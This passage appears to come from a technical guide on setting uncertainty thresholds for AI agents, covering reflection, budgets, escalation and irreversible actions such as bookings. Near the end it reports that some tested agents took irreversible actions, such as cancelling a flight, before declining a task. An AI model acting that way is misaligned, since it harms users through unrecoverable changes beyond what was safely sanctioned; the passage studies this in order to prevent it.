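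Further training can change the best threshold even if the model's first answers stay the same. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) studies models that answer questions about videos and then reflect. Suppose reflection fixes a fraction $f$ of wrong answers and breaks a fraction $b$ of right ones. If training rewards only the final answer, a right first answer raises the expected reward by $1-f-b$, which is 0.5 when $f=0.4$ and $b=0.1$. As reflection fixes more wrong answers, training gives less reward for getting the first answer right. In the experiments, reflection went from lowering accuracy to raising it, while the accuracy of first answers barely changed. A threshold chosen before such training would probably be too low afterwards.

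Different tasks may also need different settings. AUQ's default is 0.85 for household tasks and shopping but 0.95 for research reports.

A builder can re-estimate $f$ and $b$ by having the agent reflect on a random sample of steps, including some with high confidence, and checking whether each action was right before and after. Small samples give only a rough threshold. With 100 wrong and 100 right actions, sampling error in the earlier example would typically put it between about 0.62 and 0.77. This is tolerable because misjudging steps near the threshold loses little, unless many confidence reports fall within that range.

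### Working within a budget

Sometimes a builder can make only a limited number of extra calls. Piatrashyn and colleagues set their threshold for handing steps to a larger model by aiming for five such calls per episode. They ran the small model alone on 100 episodes, recorded its uncertainty at every step, and picked the threshold that would have come closest to that target. This method doesn't require labelling actions as right or wrong.

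Once the larger model takes over some steps, the episode follows a different course, so the small model's later uncertainty no longer matches the calibration runs. Piatrashyn and colleagues found this effect small and suggest adjusting the threshold during a trial period with handovers switched on. With reported confidence, clustering may also make the target rate unreachable. In the AUQ sweep, a builder who wanted the agent to reflect at half of the steps could choose about 35% or 77%, but nothing in between.

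In the break-even model, a tight budget has the same effect as a higher $c$. A budget that covers only steps where $q$ is below 0.5 is equivalent to raising $c$ from 0.05 to $0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. If the budget covers more than the steps below the break-even threshold, the builder should leave the rest unspent.

### Irreversible actions

Zhang and colleagues suggest lowering AUQ's threshold for high-stakes actions, such as those that spend money, and raising it for steps that the agent can undo. But under their own rule, a lower threshold produces less reflection, so the threshold should be higher for high-stakes actions, where the agent needs to be more careful.

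Raising the threshold for reflection helps only up to a point. As the stakes rise, the resources reflection uses become small relative to the value of a right action, so $c$ approaches zero and the break-even threshold approaches $f/(f+b)$, which is 0.8 in the example. Above that level, reflection would break more right actions than it would fix wrong ones, so a risky action needs a different kind of check.

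Suppose the agent can ask the traveller to confirm the date before it pays, and that the traveller always notices a mistake. If a wrong booking costs \$40 and the interruption costs the equivalent of \$1, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 1/40, which sets the threshold at a confidence of 0.975. For a click that costs at most 50 cents to undo, asking is never worthwhile, because the interruption costs more than the mistake.

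*CASEL* (2026) builds a similar calculation into an agent. At each step, the program multiplies the estimated chance of error by the estimated consequence. If the product is above a threshold, the agent is not allowed to carry out the action directly. The program then weighs the remaining risk against the burden of each alternative, such as checking, asking the user, declining or getting approval, and chooses one. Reversibility separately limits which alternatives are available. For example, the agent may be able to try out a change in a test environment first, but only if the change is reversible. The program can also keep a running total of the risk from direct actions, which makes the agent more cautious once many small risks have added up.

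The controller in *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) chooses the option with the highest expected value instead of using a fixed threshold. Its options are to ask the user, search for information, take a reversible action or commit to an irreversible one. It learns the expected values from experiments that return to the same saved state and try different actions.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step limits which corrections remain possible, so the harm from a mistake there includes its effects on later steps. If the agent books the wrong train and then reserves a hotel to match, the mistake puts both bookings at risk.

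Better tools can reduce the harm from wrong actions when a better threshold can't. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four kinds: those that change nothing, those that can be undone exactly, those the agent can only compensate for, and those it can't repair at all. Once an agent has taken an unsuitable action of either of the last two kinds, a better prompt or model can't remove the harm. A builder can add a way to cancel, or arrange the work so that irreversible steps come last. For example, if the rail site lets the agent hold seats without paying, checking the held booking could still catch the wrong month.

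The program has to enforce the threshold before the agent acts. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 leading models on tasks, including some where the agent should not act. Some agents took an irreversible action before saying that they were declining the task. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. A careful agent would check that it can rebook before cancelling. If the program reads the agent's doubts only after the cancellation, even a well-chosen threshold can't prevent it.
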